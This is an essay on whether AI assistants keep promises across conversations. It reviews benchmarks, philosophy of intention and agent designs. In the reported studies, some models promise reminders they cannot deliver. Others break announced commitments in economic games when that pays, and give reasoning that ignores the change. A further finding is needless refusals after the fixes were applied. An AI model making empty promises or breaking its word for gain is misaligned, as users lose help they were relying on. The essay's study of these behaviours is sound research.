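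The failure rate also depends on the choice of requests. With no tools, and counting both roles, the template requests failed 51.7% of the time, the voice commands 26.2% and the support requests 12.0%. The templates supply nearly all the memory requests, which failed 82.0% of the time. Every request in the set also invites a promise, whereas Mara's assistant made one without being asked. The closest estimate for ordinary use comes from the researchers' own analysis of logs from 2023 and 2024, when the assistants had no tools. The checker flagged 2.7 empty commitments per 1,000 replies, and human reviewers confirmed only about one in seven of a sample, which suggests a true rate of about 0.4 per 1,000. People now ask assistants for later action more often, so today's rate is probably higher.

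### Three fixes and what they cost

The researchers tried three ways to stop the small models from promising what they could not deliver. The simplest was the paragraph of facts, which included, for example, that the model runs only when the user sends a message. The second was a set of instructions that named the tool to call and directed the model never to promise a later action without calling it. In the third, the checker reviewed each finished reply, and the same model rewrote any reply the checker flagged. The table gives the change from each method, in percentage points, for the generic assistant.

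| Fix | Failures with no tools (45.9% before) | Failures with a scheduler (14.8% before) | Needless refusals with a scheduler (6.9% before) |
|---|---|---|---|
| State the facts | −20.9 | −0.1 | +1.9 |
| Give instructions | −40.6 | −4.4 | +8.8 |
| Check and rewrite | −42.5 | −12.5 | +0.8 |

Stating the facts helped a lot when the assistant could do nothing later, but made no measurable difference when it had a scheduler. Knowing that it cannot act between messages does not lead a model to set the reminder now. The instructions made some models careful, but those models often declined reminders they could have set. Rewriting did best on both counts, although it cannot add a missing tool call. It changes "I'll remind you on Friday at nine" to an admission that the assistant has not arranged anything, so the user gets an honest answer but still has no reminder.

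Memory requests were the hardest to fix. With no tools, the models failed on 82% of them at first, on 56% once they had the facts, on 28% with the instructions, and on 14% after rewriting. In the setup with memory, rewriting raised needless refusals by 5.0 points. For Mara, a needless refusal would mean the assistant telling her it cannot remember when it can, and she would have to keep track of the error herself.

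Each run in this study ends with the assistant's reply, so the study does not test whether an assistant keeps even an anchored promise later in the same conversation or in another conversation.

### Acting when the moment comes

Psychologists call remembering to do something later prospective memory, as opposed to retrospective memory, or recalling what happened. One test of prospective memory is Virtual Week, a board game in which players move through simulated days and have to remember errands along the way. *PM-Bench* (Liu and Gabriel, 2026) turned it into a test for language models.

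The simulated week has 80 steps. At each one, the model reads a short scene and picks one of three everyday activities to move to the next step. It can also choose actions from a menu that mixes real errands with decoys. Some errands are due at a set time and others when a particular event happens. The model sees the clock, the email inbox and nine other sources only if it asks to look at them. The errands most like Mara's case are the seven that span more than one day, such as bringing a pickup code after noticing the light on the package locker.

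The score has to penalize both missed errands and needless actions, since a model that chose everything on the menu would never miss one. Liu and Gabriel use

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN),

where TP is the number of due errands the model chose, FP the number of actions it chose that were not due, and FN the number of due errands it missed. If three errands are due and the model picks one of them plus a decoy, its score for that step is 2 / (2 + 1 + 2), or 40%. The score for the whole week adds up the three counts over all the steps first.

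The paper reports results for eight models in eight configurations. With no extra help, the models averaged 60.0%. The best average, 65.1%, came from letting the model switch on a periodic reminder to check its sources. The abstract gives 65.1% as the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.4, but in the detailed results that figure is the average of all eight models, and GPT-5.4 scored 79.1% in that configuration. Most of the gain came from one small model, Qwen3-8B, which rose from 42.0% to 71.9%, so it is not clear that the reminder helps models in general.

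No configuration succeeded in more than 50.0% of attempts at errands that ran across days. Eight models each tried seven such errands, and the best result was 28 successes in 56 attempts, compared with 25 when the models had no help, so the differences are small. Keeping a to-do list lowered the rate to 37.5%. The researchers capped the list at five items and told the model to keep the most urgent, which makes an errand for a later day an obvious one to drop. Memory systems have similar limits, and a promise about Thursday may not seem important enough to store on Monday.

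At one step, GPT-5.4 had two errands due, one prompted by the scene in front of it and one carried over from an earlier day, and it did only the first. Mara's assistant would make the same mistake on Thursday if it shortened the summary and stopped there.

PM-Bench and ProactiveBench, both used in *Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents* (2026), do not test whether an agent keeps a promise across separate conversations. The week in PM-Bench is one continuous run, and the scenario assigns the errands. In ProactiveBench, an agent follows streams of coding and writing activity and decides when to offer help, without having promised to.

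*TriggerBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the situation on Thursday, because its tests can include a competing request. Early in a dialogue, the user mentions something without asking for a reminder, for instance that they have put a cello in the trunk of a taxi. Later, after the conversation has moved on, the user says they have arrived, and a good assistant mentions the cello. In some of the 1,265 tasks, the user's later message also contains an unrelated request. In others, the user has already dealt with the problem, and the assistant should not bring it up.

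Much of the difficulty was in acting on information the model still had. OpenAI's GPT-4o answered at least 98% of direct questions about the earlier fact correctly, even in a dialogue of 100,000 tokens. Without a question to prompt it, it raised the matter more than 90% of the time in the shortest dialogues and less than 40% of the time in the longest. Models also did worse when the triggering message included another request. GPT-4.1, for example, raised the matter in 73.4% of cases when the message stood alone and in 36.7% when it came with another request. Mara's message on Thursday also includes another request, for help with the summary.

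More encouragingly for Mara, GPT-4.1 did much better when the user had explicitly asked for a heads-up. In the tasks about tracking where things are or what state they are in, its success rate with a competing request rose from 25.0% to 60.2%. An entry that reads "Promised Mara to raise the budget error first" would presumably work more like an explicit request than like a passing remark about a cello.

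How the software supplied the earlier text also made a difference. With a competing request, GPT-4.1 spoke up in 23.0% to 33.6% of cases when the software searched past turns or stored memories for relevant items, and in 53.9% when the system also kept a short list of key facts always in view. That system also did better than giving the model the whole dialogue. The researchers think the searches missed the fact because the triggering message shared few words with it. On this evidence, Mara's promise would be safer in something like ChatGPT's saved memories than in a searchable history.

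Models that gave more reminders also gave them when they should not have. GPT-5.2, at its highest reasoning setting, gave the reminder in 98.2% of plain cases and 91.6% of those with a competing request. But when the user had already dealt with the problem, it responded correctly in only 43.9% of cases, compared with 82.7% for GPT-4o, which gave far fewer reminders. On Thursday, GPT-5.2 might well bring up the budget first even if Mara had said she had already corrected the total. OpenAI has since released stronger models, including the GPT-6.1 Sol of the earlier study, and some of these numbers have probably improved.

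TriggerBench does not test promises across separate conversations either, because each test takes place within one dialogue and the assistant has made no promise. The *DyadMem* benchmark by Tao and colleagues is the closest of these studies in that respect because it uses separate sessions, but it scores answers to questions about the past. Even so, its results suggest that software may fail to find a correctly stored promise. Tao and colleagues gave each model a store of correct entries and asked it to pick the ones a question called for. When the models could pick only as many entries as there were to find, the open-weight models found 50.6% of them on average and the proprietary models 54.6%.

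In a direct test, an assistant would make an unprompted promise in one conversation, and only the product's own memory would carry it into a second, which would open with a request about something else. Researchers could then check whether the assistant kept the promise and whether it avoided bringing it up after the matter was settled. The studies described here include most of the parts of such a test, but none combines them.

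### Breaking a promise because it pays

People also fail to keep promises that they remember and could keep. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* with nine models and six standard games from economics. In each game, the players announce what they will do and then choose in private. Before the model chooses, the researchers tell it what every player, including itself, has announced.

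In the public goods game, each player starts with five tokens and decides how many to put into a common pool. The pool grows by half and the players share it equally. With three players, the payoff is

payoff = (5 − a) + 1.5S / 3,

where a is the player's own contribution and S is the total. A player gets back only half of every token put in. Someone who announced a contribution of five and then contributes nothing gains 2.5 tokens, and each of the other two loses 2.5.

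Across all the games, the models departed from their announcements in 56.6% of scenarios, from 29.4% for the smaller of the two Qwen3 models to 68.2% for Gemini 3 Flash. They were most willing to do so when it benefited them without harming the group. They took such options 72.9% of the time on average when they were available, against 38.4% for options that benefited them but harmed the group. Behavior varied widely between models. In the three-player public goods game, GPT-5 and three other models went back on their announcement in 83% of scenarios, while the smaller Qwen3 model never did. One possible announcement in six was to contribute nothing, which left nothing to gain by breaking it, so those four models broke their word almost every time they could gain from it.

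The announcements in these games are closer to statements of intention than to the promises in the paper's title, because nobody asks for or accepts them. The models also did not choose their announcements, which the researchers assigned so that every model would face the same opportunities. The instructions told each model that its goal was to maximize its payout. In one game, a bar is only fun when fewer than half the players go, so a player who said they would stay home and then goes to a half-empty bar has wronged nobody. The 38.4% is therefore the more telling figure, because those deviations hurt people who might have relied on the announcement.

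Shi and colleagues argue that if models break commitments that someone else assigned to them, they would likely break their own too. That is a guess, and models might keep their own commitments either more or less often than assigned ones. But the assigned announcement resembles what Thursday's assistant gets, which is a line of text reporting that it has promised something, in words it may not have chosen. Each game is played once, in one exchange, so the study does not test promises across separate conversations. It does show that, even with the commitment in plain view, many models break it when another instruction conflicts with it.

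### Unable, forgetful or defecting

If Thursday's assistant goes straight to the summary, any of these causes could explain the failure. If memory was off, or the assistant never saved the promise on Monday, Thursday's assistant could not have kept it, and the mistake was in what the assistant wrote or failed to save on Monday.

An assistant can forget a promise in two ways. The software may not put the saved entry into the model's context, or the entry may be there but the model may not act on it, as when GPT-4o could answer a question about an earlier fact but did not bring it up. Better search, or always keeping the entry in context, would help with the first problem. The second depends more on the model and on how clearly the entry is worded as something still to be done.

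The assistant defects if it has the entry, could act on it, and does something else because that serves another goal better. Mara's assistant has no tokens to win, but it has other instructions. Suppose the company had told it to finish tasks in as few words as possible. Raising the budget error would then conflict slightly with that instruction, and the assistant might leave the error out for that reason.

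Asking whether someone had a promise in mind is the usual way to tell forgetting from defecting in people, but it works poorly for AI models. Shi and colleagues had another model, GPT-5.1, rate the reasoning the models gave in 20,428 cases where they went back on an announcement. For most models, the majority of ratings were low, meaning that the reasoning either ignored the announcement or mentioned it without acknowledging the change. Yet the announcement was a line or two above the decision, and the models were much more likely to depart from it when doing so benefited them and did not harm the group. Pure forgetfulness would not produce that pattern. Shi and colleagues also note that the written reasoning may leave out much of what determines the choice.

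With an AI assistant, unlike with a person, an engineer who has the logs could rerun Thursday's conversation many times, keeping the same entry and request but removing the instruction to be brief. If the assistant then brought up the budget far more often, the instruction was keeping it from fulfilling the promise. If it still ignored the budget just as often, the entry probably never had much effect.

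## Bratman's account of intentions that last

An engineer can rerun Thursday's conversation to find out whether Monday's entry changes what the assistant does, but the rerun won't show how much the entry should change it. The philosopher Michael Bratman's planning theory is probably the most influential account of how a person's decision on one day can properly guide them on another. He set it out in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) and was still working on its foundations in the essays of *Planning, Time, and Self-Governance* (2018).

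### Why people settle things in advance

Bratman gives reasons for Mara to decide on Monday, even though she will know more on Thursday. People have limited time and attention for thinking, and the moment for acting is often a bad moment for it. They also have to coordinate their actions with other people's and with their own at other times. If Mara decides on Monday to finish the application on Thursday afternoon, a colleague in finance can keep that afternoon free for her questions. Luca Ferrero (2022), in *Agency and time*, adds that nobody can act at a distance. Anyone who wants to do something that takes several days must do it in steps, each at its own time, and their motives may change along the way.

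Plans of this kind are usually partial. Mara decides to finish on Thursday but leaves open whether to begin with the summary or the budget. The plan gives her a framework, and she fills in the details as the day gets closer.

Bratman argued that an intention is a distinct attitude, not just a desire combined with a suitable belief, as many philosophers had held. Someone who wants to play basketball this afternoon may also want to finish a book, and the two desires compete until she decides. Once she intends to play, the matter is settled, and she normally stops comparing the options and starts looking for her shoes. Her intention will also direct what she does in the afternoon, whereas a desire would only influence it.

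### Three norms and a filter

A person can rationally want things they cannot have together, or want an end without wanting the means. People hold plans to stricter standards, and Bratman (2016) asks in *The Rational Dynamics of Planning Agency* why they should.

One standard is that a person's intentions should be consistent with each other and with her beliefs, so that she could carry all of them out. Bratman illustrated how strict this is with someone who plays two video games at once, one with each hand. The games are linked so that she cannot win both, but it still makes sense for her to try at each, because that improves her chance of winning one. Bratman concluded that she aims to win each game without intending to win either, since those intentions would be inconsistent.

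Another standard concerns means and ends. In Ferrero's version (*Diachronic Constraints of Practical Rationality*, 2012), a person who intends to do one thing and believes that a second is a necessary means to it ought to intend the second too. If Monday's assistant intended to raise the budget error on Thursday and had the information that only a memory entry would make that possible, it should also have intended to write the entry. The test for anchored promises in *Empty Commitments* checks for much the same thing from the outside.

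The last standard is stability. Someone with a settled plan should not reconsider it every time it comes to mind. Consistency and means-end coherence apply to what a person has in mind at a single moment, while stability applies across time. Philosophers dispute stability much more than the other two.

Together these norms let an agent use an intention to rule out options before weighing them. On Thursday the assistant could only shorten the summary, shorten it and mention the budget at the end, or start with the budget. If it compared these on their merits, it might well choose one of the first two, since Mara asked for the summary. But if it intends to raise the budget before anything else, both of those replies conflict with that intention, so it would drop them without comparing them. It would still have to weigh ways of raising the error, such as in one sentence or with a corrected table.

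An intention that filters options keeps small conveniences out of the comparison altogether, while a strong reason is weighed against them. If Monday's decision were only a strong reason, enough conveniences on Thursday (a shorter reply, a closer match to the request) could add up to outweigh it. The filter cannot be absolute, though, or nobody could change their plans in response to new information.

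### What Thursday's assistant should leave closed

If Monday's undertaking is an intention, the assistant should not reconsider on Thursday whether to raise the error or whether to raise it first. Mara's request for something else is not a reason to reconsider, because the assistant could already have expected on Monday that she might come back with another task, and the words "before anything else" had a purpose only if she did. A general instruction to keep answers short is not a reason either, if it was already in force on Monday.

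New facts, however, can justify changing the plan. The plan loses its point if Mara writes that she has corrected the total, or if the attached file shows that the figures now add up or that there never was an error because Monday's assistant counted one line twice. An urgent message could also justify a change. Mara might say that the funder's portal closes in five minutes and she needs the summary for a different application. In the TriggerBench tests, GPT-5.2 often gave a reminder after the user had dealt with the problem. In Bratman's terms, that model's plans were too stable.

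Checking whether a fact matters also takes thought, and someone who constantly asked whether to reconsider would lose most of the benefit of having decided. Bratman therefore gives a large role to habit. People usually carry on with a plan without deciding whether to reconsider it, until certain kinds of news make them stop and think. An assistant's equivalent of these habits comes from its training and instructions, so its developers largely determine how easily it abandons a plan.

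The argument from limited time is weaker for a language model than for Mara, because the model can go through the considerations about her budget in seconds. The need for coordination remains, because Mara may have arranged her own Thursday around what she read on Monday. An assistant whose context contains only a one-line entry is also short of information, even if it has plenty of time.

### Is it just rule-worship?

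The philosopher J. J. C. Smart accused some utilitarians of "rule-worship" for telling people to follow generally useful rules even when they could see that breaking one would do more good. The same charge can be made against stable intentions. Having stable plans may pay off in general, but that seems no reason to stick to a particular plan when one can see that dropping it would be better. Bratman raises a similar worry himself, asking why holding to a past decision is not a kind of bad faith. The term comes from Jean-Paul Sartre, who described a gambler who has sincerely resolved to stop but finds at the gaming table that his resolution has no hold on him unless he makes it again. Niko Kolodny has suggested that coherence for its own sake is little more than psychic tidiness.

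Bratman's early reply was to assess habits of reconsideration by their results. A person is reasonable not to reconsider an intention if this comes from a habit that serves her well overall. He limited this to cases where she carries on without deliberating, so it does not require her to keep a plan that she has reconsidered and found to be worse. He also conjectured that people designing artificial planners might do without the limit. A designer can build in the policy that works best over many cases, and the charge of rule-worship has less force against a designer than against a person who sees a better option.

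By 2017, in *Rational Planning Agency*, Bratman thought that the practical benefits of planning could not explain why the norms apply in each particular case, so he added an argument from self-governance. People govern themselves at a given moment when their plans fit together well enough to form a standpoint from which they act. Someone who intends two incompatible things has no clear standpoint on that question. To govern themselves over time, people also need their plans at different times to connect, as when someone plans on Monday to do something on Thursday and then acts on Thursday to carry out that plan. Bratman compares this to a string quartet, whose members have plans that refer to and depend on one another's. By analogy, a person who follows through on an earlier plan is acting together with herself. Since planning agents have reason to govern their own lives, they have some reason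 to follow through in each case.

Bratman calls the result "a modest plan conservatism". It matters most when the other reasons do not settle the question. Sartre wrote about a student during the Second World War who had to choose between joining the Free French and staying with his mother, with no common measure for the two. The student could reverse his choice every week without making a mistake about the reasons on either side. Bratman thinks the earlier choice should count for something here, against what Sartre called "the total inefficacy of the past resolution".

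The argument depends on people having reason to want self-governance over time, and someone content to live from day to day may not see a reason to want it. The argument is even harder to extend to the assistant, which would need a life of its own to govern. Whether shared plans could make Monday's and Thursday's conversations parts of one life is a question about identity. The coordinating role of plans is easier to extend to the assistant, because it does not depend on whose life the plan belongs to.

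### Handing the decision to an earlier self

Ferrero (2010), in *Decisions, Diachronic Autonomy & the Division of Deliberative Labor*, offers a different reason to act on an earlier decision. On his account, someone who decides on Monday and acts on that decision on Thursday lets her earlier self do the deliberating for her. She is still in rational control on Thursday, and Ferrero rejects the idea that her decision sets off the action whatever she thinks by then.

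Ferrero explains how with a notion from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz. An exclusionary reason is a reason to leave certain other reasons out of account. A decision made on Monday normally gives a person on Thursday a reason to act as she decided, and also a reason to disregard everything else that bears on the choice. She can rely on her memory of deciding or on any other reliable record of the decision. The record stands in for the decision she would make if she thought the matter through again, and it has this authority only if four conditions hold:

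- On Monday she was not irrational, weak-willed or otherwise unfit to decide.
- On Thursday she is in no better position to decide than she was on Monday.
- On Monday she decided from the concerns and values that she has on Thursday.
- She can reasonably expect to reach the same conclusion if she deliberated afresh in conditions as good as Monday's.

If Thursday's assistant has only the entry in its context, it is worse placed than Monday's, which had the figures. Ferrero says that worsening conditions make relying on the earlier decision more pressing, so the assistant should raise the error without judging its importance. If Mara attaches the whole application, the assistant is at least as well placed as it was on Monday and can check the total. If the company replaced the model on Wednesday or rewrote its instructions, the two assistants may no longer share the same concerns, and the record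 would lose some of its authority.

An engineer can test whether an assistant would reach the same conclusion again, while a person can only guess about herself. The engineer could give the current model Monday's transcript with the promise removed and ask it many times what it would do first when Mara returned. If it nearly always chose the budget, Ferrero's last condition would hold.

Bratman's account explains why a later self may trust an earlier one, but it also implies that a decision has no authority over a later self who can be expected to disagree. That seems right for Mara's private plan to start with the summary. It fits badly with what the assistant told her, because her complaint on Thursday would stand whether or not a new run of the model agreed with Monday's.

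### Temptation

The hardest cases for stability are those in which people can predict they will change their minds. Bratman describes a pianist who plays in a club every night and dines beforehand with a friend who loves wine. Before dinner, the pianist thinks one glass is best, because two would spoil her playing. When the friend offers a second, she judges that drinking it would be better just this once. If she drinks it, she will wish after the performance that she had refused.

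Richard Holton argues that people form resolutions to stop this reconsideration. The pianist expects that the wine will change her judgment, so on his view she should not reopen the question while the bottle is on the table. Bratman allows her to reconsider the second glass on its merits. She can still refuse it, because she recognizes that her present preference is temporary and does not represent where she stands over time, and because she expects to regret giving in.

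She might still reconsider and conclude that she should drink. *Rational Resoluteness and Intrapersonal Disagreement* (2021) argues, against Holton, that acting on that conclusion can be irrational. Her earlier, resolute self disagrees with her, and that may be a reason to doubt her present judgment, as a colleague's disagreement might be. Ferrero's 2022 overview reports an opposing doubt from Chrisoula Andreou. If a person is really a series of momentary selves with different values, it is unclear why tonight's self should give priority to the values of the self who sat down to dinner.

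As far as anyone knows, an assistant has no cravings, but it can face something like the pianist's predicament. Thursday's request and a company instruction to be brief both push it toward the summary. In the economic games that Shi and colleagues used, models often departed from an announcement when the payoffs favored doing so. Holton's remedy would be to instruct Mara's assistant not to reopen the matter while it is handling a competing request. This would also stop the assistant from noticing that she had already fixed the total, unless the instruction made an exception for such news.

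### A reputation with oneself

Economists and psychologists have a different explanation of how people hold themselves to decisions. The psychiatrist George Ainslie described willpower as a kind of bargaining among a person's successive selves, in which each choice sets a precedent for later ones, so someone who gives in today has less reason to expect to hold out tomorrow.

Bénabou and Tirole (2004), in *Willpower and Personal Rules*, turned this into an economic model of rules such as diets, savings targets and resolutions to jog twice a week. In the model, people give too much weight to the present and remember past temptations imperfectly. A dieter who remembered exactly how strong last week's temptation was would learn nothing new about herself from having given in. Because she remembers eating the cake but not how strongly she was tempted, she takes the lapse as evidence about what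 sort of person she is. If she expects to fail again, she has less reason to make the effort, so protecting her good opinion of herself is a reason to refuse the cake now.

The model also predicts that some people will follow rules that are too strict. People who are afraid of looking weak to themselves may treat every small choice as a test, and Bénabou and Tirole connect this to miserliness, workaholism and anorexia. In one experiment they cite, about a quarter of participants chose a luxury prize such as a massage over cash worth at least as much, explaining that they would have spent the cash on things like rent. Bénabou and Tirole acknowledge that no study had yet directly tested whether self-reputation makes people keep such rules, though one experiment supported the closely related idea that people resist a temptation for fear of giving in again.

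*Agents Can Get Stuck in Self-distrusting Equilibria*, an online essay, describes a more recent version by de Font-Reaulx (2025). In a repeated game, an agent's "day" self makes commitments and its "night" self has to carry them out, which it does to build a reputation that will be useful in later rounds. The essay points out that the model treats the day and night selves as the same two players in every round, although each round stands for a different day. It also gives an example of the process going wrong, in which Dean works late every night because he doesn't believe that tomorrow's Dean would work hard even if he were rested. Each night's choice makes sense given what he expects of his later selves, yet all of them would be better off if he slept.

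Ferrero objects that accounts based on reputation turn a decision into a device for manipulating a later self. The dieter who refuses the cake to protect her record is responding to a new incentive, which would be just as strong if she had good grounds for ending the diet. With an ordinary decision, a person who sees that it was mistaken can simply change her mind.

The mechanism barely applies to an assistant. If an assistant skips the budget on Thursday, the lapse won't serve as a precedent in later conversations unless the software records it. Bénabou and Tirole note that people can regulate themselves better by keeping a record of their behavior, and a developer could have an assistant write entries such as "Promised Mara X, did not do it". But the dieter gains something by holding out, and it is unclear what an assistant would gain from seeing that it had kept its promises. It might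 even take a list of broken promises as a description of how it usually behaves, and break more.

### Whose plan it is to change

All these accounts explain why people should stick to their own decisions, but also allow them to revise those decisions. Someone who drops a plan for no reason is fickle, but she wrongs nobody unless others were counting on it. A promisor cannot simply revise a promise, because normally only the promisee can release her from it.

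Suppose Mara attaches the funder's rules on Thursday, and the assistant finds that her department is not eligible for the grant. If Monday's sentence expressed only an intention, the assistant can sensibly change its plan and raise eligibility first, without mentioning the change. If the sentence was a promise to raise the budget first, Mara decides whether something else may come before it. She would surely agree in this case, and the assistant could reasonably act on that assumption and tell her so. But suppose the assistant had instead judged that the budget error was too small to bother her with. That might be reason enough to revise an intention, but if the assistant had made a promise, it could not presume her agreement.

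Personal rules, which Bénabou and Tirole call "promises to oneself", are a useful contrast. The quotation marks are theirs, and they are needed because the person who wants to be released from such a promise can also grant the release. The promise therefore binds about as firmly as a resolution.

### Persistent goals

Computer scientists took up the theory almost immediately. Bratman, David Israel and Martha Pollack designed IRMA (1988), an architecture for artificial agents with limited resources for deliberation. Its filter discards options that conflict with the agent's current plans, and an override lets through options important enough to justify reconsidering those plans. Researchers could vary how readily the agent revised its intentions, making it stubborn, opportunistic or capricious. IRMA is one of the BDI (belief, desire and intention) architectures.

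Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque gave the idea of commitment a logical definition in *Intention Is Choice with Commitment* (1990). Their central concept is the persistent goal. In their notation, an agent x has the persistent goal p if

BEL(x, ¬p) ∧ GOAL(x, LATER p) ∧ BEFORE(BEL(x, p) ∨ BEL(x, □¬p), ¬GOAL(x, LATER p)).

An agent has a persistent goal that p when it believes that p is not yet true and has the goal that p become true later. It cannot drop this goal until it believes either that p is true or that p never will be. To intend an action is, roughly, to have the persistent goal of doing it knowingly.

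Let p be "the assistant has raised the budget error with Mara before anything else". The definition keeps the assistant from dropping this goal when something more attractive turns up, but it is too rigid if Mara has already corrected the total. The assistant could still raise the error with her, so the definition would require it to. Cohen and Levesque dealt with such cases by making a goal relative to a further condition, q, and letting the agent drop the goal when it believes q is false. Here q could be "the total is still wrong".

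The definition also treats failure oddly. If the assistant begins with the summary on Thursday, it can no longer raise the budget first, and once it believes this, the definition allows it to drop the goal. This is sensible for an intention, since there is no use in pursuing the impossible. But someone who breaks a promise still has something to put right, and the persistent goal cannot represent that. Choosing "Mara still wants this" as q gives her wishes a role, which brings the definition closer to a promise. The assistant would still act on its belief about what she wants, though, so a mistaken belief would free it as easily as her actual consent.

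### Messages that wait to be sent

These logics specify when an agent may drop a goal, but not when it should act on one. Dias Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, calls this the activation problem and argues that a standing intention can stay dormant, become active or give way, depending on the situation. In one of his examples, an assistant notices a critical warning at work, a burst of family messages about school, and an alert that its user has not moved for hours. All three may deserve a mention, but the signals alone don't determine their order.

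*Proactive AI* (Yang, 2026) describes a prototype for conversations in which an assistant must decide when to speak. The prototype replaces the exchange of question and answer with one continuous timeline, and keeps a queue of two kinds of action the assistant may take later. A Send action stores the wording of a message, usually for a short delay. A Reconsider action stores only a time at which the system should reassess the situation and decide whether to say anything.

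In Yang's running example, a user mentions having an interview the next day, and the assistant schedules "Good luck with your interview today!" for that morning. Then the user writes that the interview is off. A simple timer would send the message anyway. In Yang's design, the user's news triggers a new plan, which can cancel the message, and the system checks every message again when it falls due before deciding whether to send it.

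A language model proposes each new plan, and ordinary fixed code decides whether to accept it. If D is the set of actions that are due, A the set that the plan accepts, and R the set that it cancels, replaces or postpones, the code requires that

A ⊆ D, A ∩ R = ∅ and D ⊆ A ∪ R.

The plan must either accept or change every due action, but not both, and it cannot accept an action that isn't due. If it leaves out a due action, the code rejects the whole plan and tries again later. The code also rejects a plan if the user sends another message while the model is still working on it. These checks prevent the assistant from losing a due action through oversight, as GPT-5.4 did at one step of PM-Bench.

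Yang cites both Bratman and Cohen and Levesque for the point that future actions must persist yet remain open to revision. His design emphasizes revision much more than persistence. Queued actions persist, but the model reconsiders each one when it falls due, and the rules don't make it give the earlier plan any weight. It can cancel a message because the facts have changed or because it now prefers silence. By Bratman's standard, the design is a good way to remember to reopen a question, but it gives plans very little stability. Yang also says that a Reconsider action does not promise any message. He illustrates the design with a worked conversation and reports no measurements of how often the model keeps to its plans.

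On Monday, the assistant could have put an action to raise the budget error in such a queue. The queue runs actions at set times, not in response to events like Mara's return, but her message on Thursday would prompt the model to make a new plan, and it would see the queued action while doing so. If the action was not yet due, the model could cancel it and raise the error in its reply. It could also cancel it and go straight to the summary without mentioning the error, and the code would accept that plan. A developer who wanted the queue to hold intentions in Bratman's sense could require the model to name a new fact before it cancels an action. For promises, the code would have to refuse the cancellation until Mara, or someone else entitled to release the assistant, agreed to it.

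## Whether a stored note can carry a commitment

Even a queue that could not drop a promise without Mara's consent would store the promise as text, and Thursday's model would still have to interpret it. The simplest such text is a single memory entry, "Promised Mara to raise the budget error first". Mara may hear about the budget on Thursday however the model interprets the entry, but the interpretation matters once something makes the promise hard to keep.

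### Three readings of one entry

The assistant might treat the entry as information about the past. It would then know that someone made Mara a promise on Monday and that she left early, and it would work out which reply would serve her best. The promise matters because she may be expecting to hear about the budget, but her request for a shorter summary matters too.

An AI assistant might treat a stored note as an inherited instruction, which it follows without having made the commitment itself. A nurse coming on shift does this when she reads "check bed four at eight" on a handover sheet. She doesn't ask whether eight is the best time or think she has promised the patient anything.

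Or it might treat the entry as its own continuing commitment, as a colleague would if he remembered telling Mara on Monday that he would bring up the budget. He would bring it up because he had said he would.

One good reply on Thursday fits all three readings, so an observer has to look at more than the reply. Four questions help distinguish the readings.

| Question | Information | Inherited instruction | Own commitment |
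|---|---|---|---|
| Does the assistant decide afresh whether to raise the error? | Yes | No | No |
| Does the entry rule out options in advance? | No, it is one reason among others | Yes, while the instruction stands | Yes |
| What would make it stop? | Anything that makes another reply look better | A new instruction from someone with authority over it | Release by Mara, or news that leaves the promise without a point |
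| How does it treat failure? | As a fact it left out | As an instruction it did not carry out | As its own broken word |

The nurse and the colleague both go ahead without reopening the question, so we can't distinguish an instruction from a commitment by looking at deliberation or ruled-out options. The difference shows more clearly in what stops the assistant from acting on the entry. Suppose that on Wednesday the company adds a rule telling the assistant to ignore entries more than two days old. If the assistant took the entry as an instruction, it now has a newer one and can go straight to the summary. If it took the entry as a commitment, it might still obey the company, but it would owe Mara an explanation.

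An engineer rerunning Thursday's conversation could also vary the wording of the note while keeping the competing demands the same. The note could read "Promised Mara to raise the budget error first", "Another assistant promised Mara to raise the budget error first", or "Raise the budget error with Mara first". If the assistant behaved identically with all three, even when challenged about a failure, it would not be distinguishing its own promises from anyone else's.

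### Grünbaum's argument

The philosopher Thor Grünbaum, in *Memory and Commitment to Do*, gives a reason to think that a note can never amount to more than information. He is writing about people. Someone assembling Ikea furniture breaks off for lunch and afterward carries on. Someone else decides to stop at a bookstore on the way home and, hours later, stops there. Neither of them makes the decision twice, yet both act autonomously and rationally. The argument runs roughly as follows:

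1. People can carry out what they settled on earlier without deciding on it again.
2. They can do so only if the commitment lasts until the time to act and comes back to them without regularly making them reconsider. This is what Bratman calls stability.
3. A note gives its reader a message to interpret and weigh before acting.
4. Someone who had only notes would therefore have to reconsider constantly.
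5. So notes alone do not retain a commitment.

Grünbaum uses Christopher Nolan's film *Memento* as an illustration. Its hero, Leonard Shelby, cannot form new long-term memories and leaves himself written messages. When he reads "Find him and kill him", he cannot tell whether he still intends this, has already done it, or is reading an order meant for somebody else or even shorthand for some fact. He also has to work out who "him" is. Because he cannot check any of this, he ought to think before he acts.

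The entry about Mara has a milder form of the same problem. It has no grammatical subject, so the wording does not show whether the assistant or a colleague in the finance office made the promise, or whether someone has already raised the error.

Grünbaum then imagines the notes inside Shelby's head, as sentences or pictures that his brain stores and supplies. He thinks this would change nothing, because Shelby would still be receiving messages from a past self and would still have to consider them. The objection would therefore apply equally to an assistant whose developer had trained the sentence "I promised Mara to raise the budget error" into the weights, if the model could only recall it.

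Grünbaum argues instead that remembering to act differs in kind from remembering a fact. The shopper stays committed to going to the bookstore all afternoon, just as people go on knowing their phone numbers while thinking about other things. When she remembers the bookstore at half past five, this standing state becomes active; she isn't calling up the information that she decided to go. Grünbaum calls this the state-transition account. He and the psychologist Søren Kyllingsbæk defended the idea of a distinct memory for intentions in *Is Remembering to Do a Special Kind of Memory?* (2020). Such a memory also helps before it is time to act. If a friend suggests meeting for a drink at half past five, the shopper can remember the bookstore and propose six.

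### Do people manage without notes?

Some theorists hold a view that Chandra Sripada calls valuationism, on which people choose at each moment by comparing the values of their options, and keep at a long project because those values stay steady. If this is right, people's memories of past decisions serve only as information, and an assistant that used its stored notes the same way would lack nothing that people have when they keep a commitment.

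*Memory, Reinforcement Learning, and Temporally Extended Agency*, a conference abstract, argues against this with the case of a disagreeable task due by Friday. A person can put it off on any day from Monday to Thursday, though each delay raises the risk that something will prevent it. People do manage to plan the task for early in the week and then do it. Models that treat every choice as a new comparison could explain this in three ways: the task wasn't really disagreeable, the person calculated that the growing risk outweighed the relief of waiting, or she rehearsed the steps until they formed a single unit. The abstract rejects all three, though it is too short to make the full case. Calculating the risk does seem able to explain some early starts. It would also let Thursday's assistant raise the budget on the merits, but the promise would carry no weight except that Mara may be relying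 on it.

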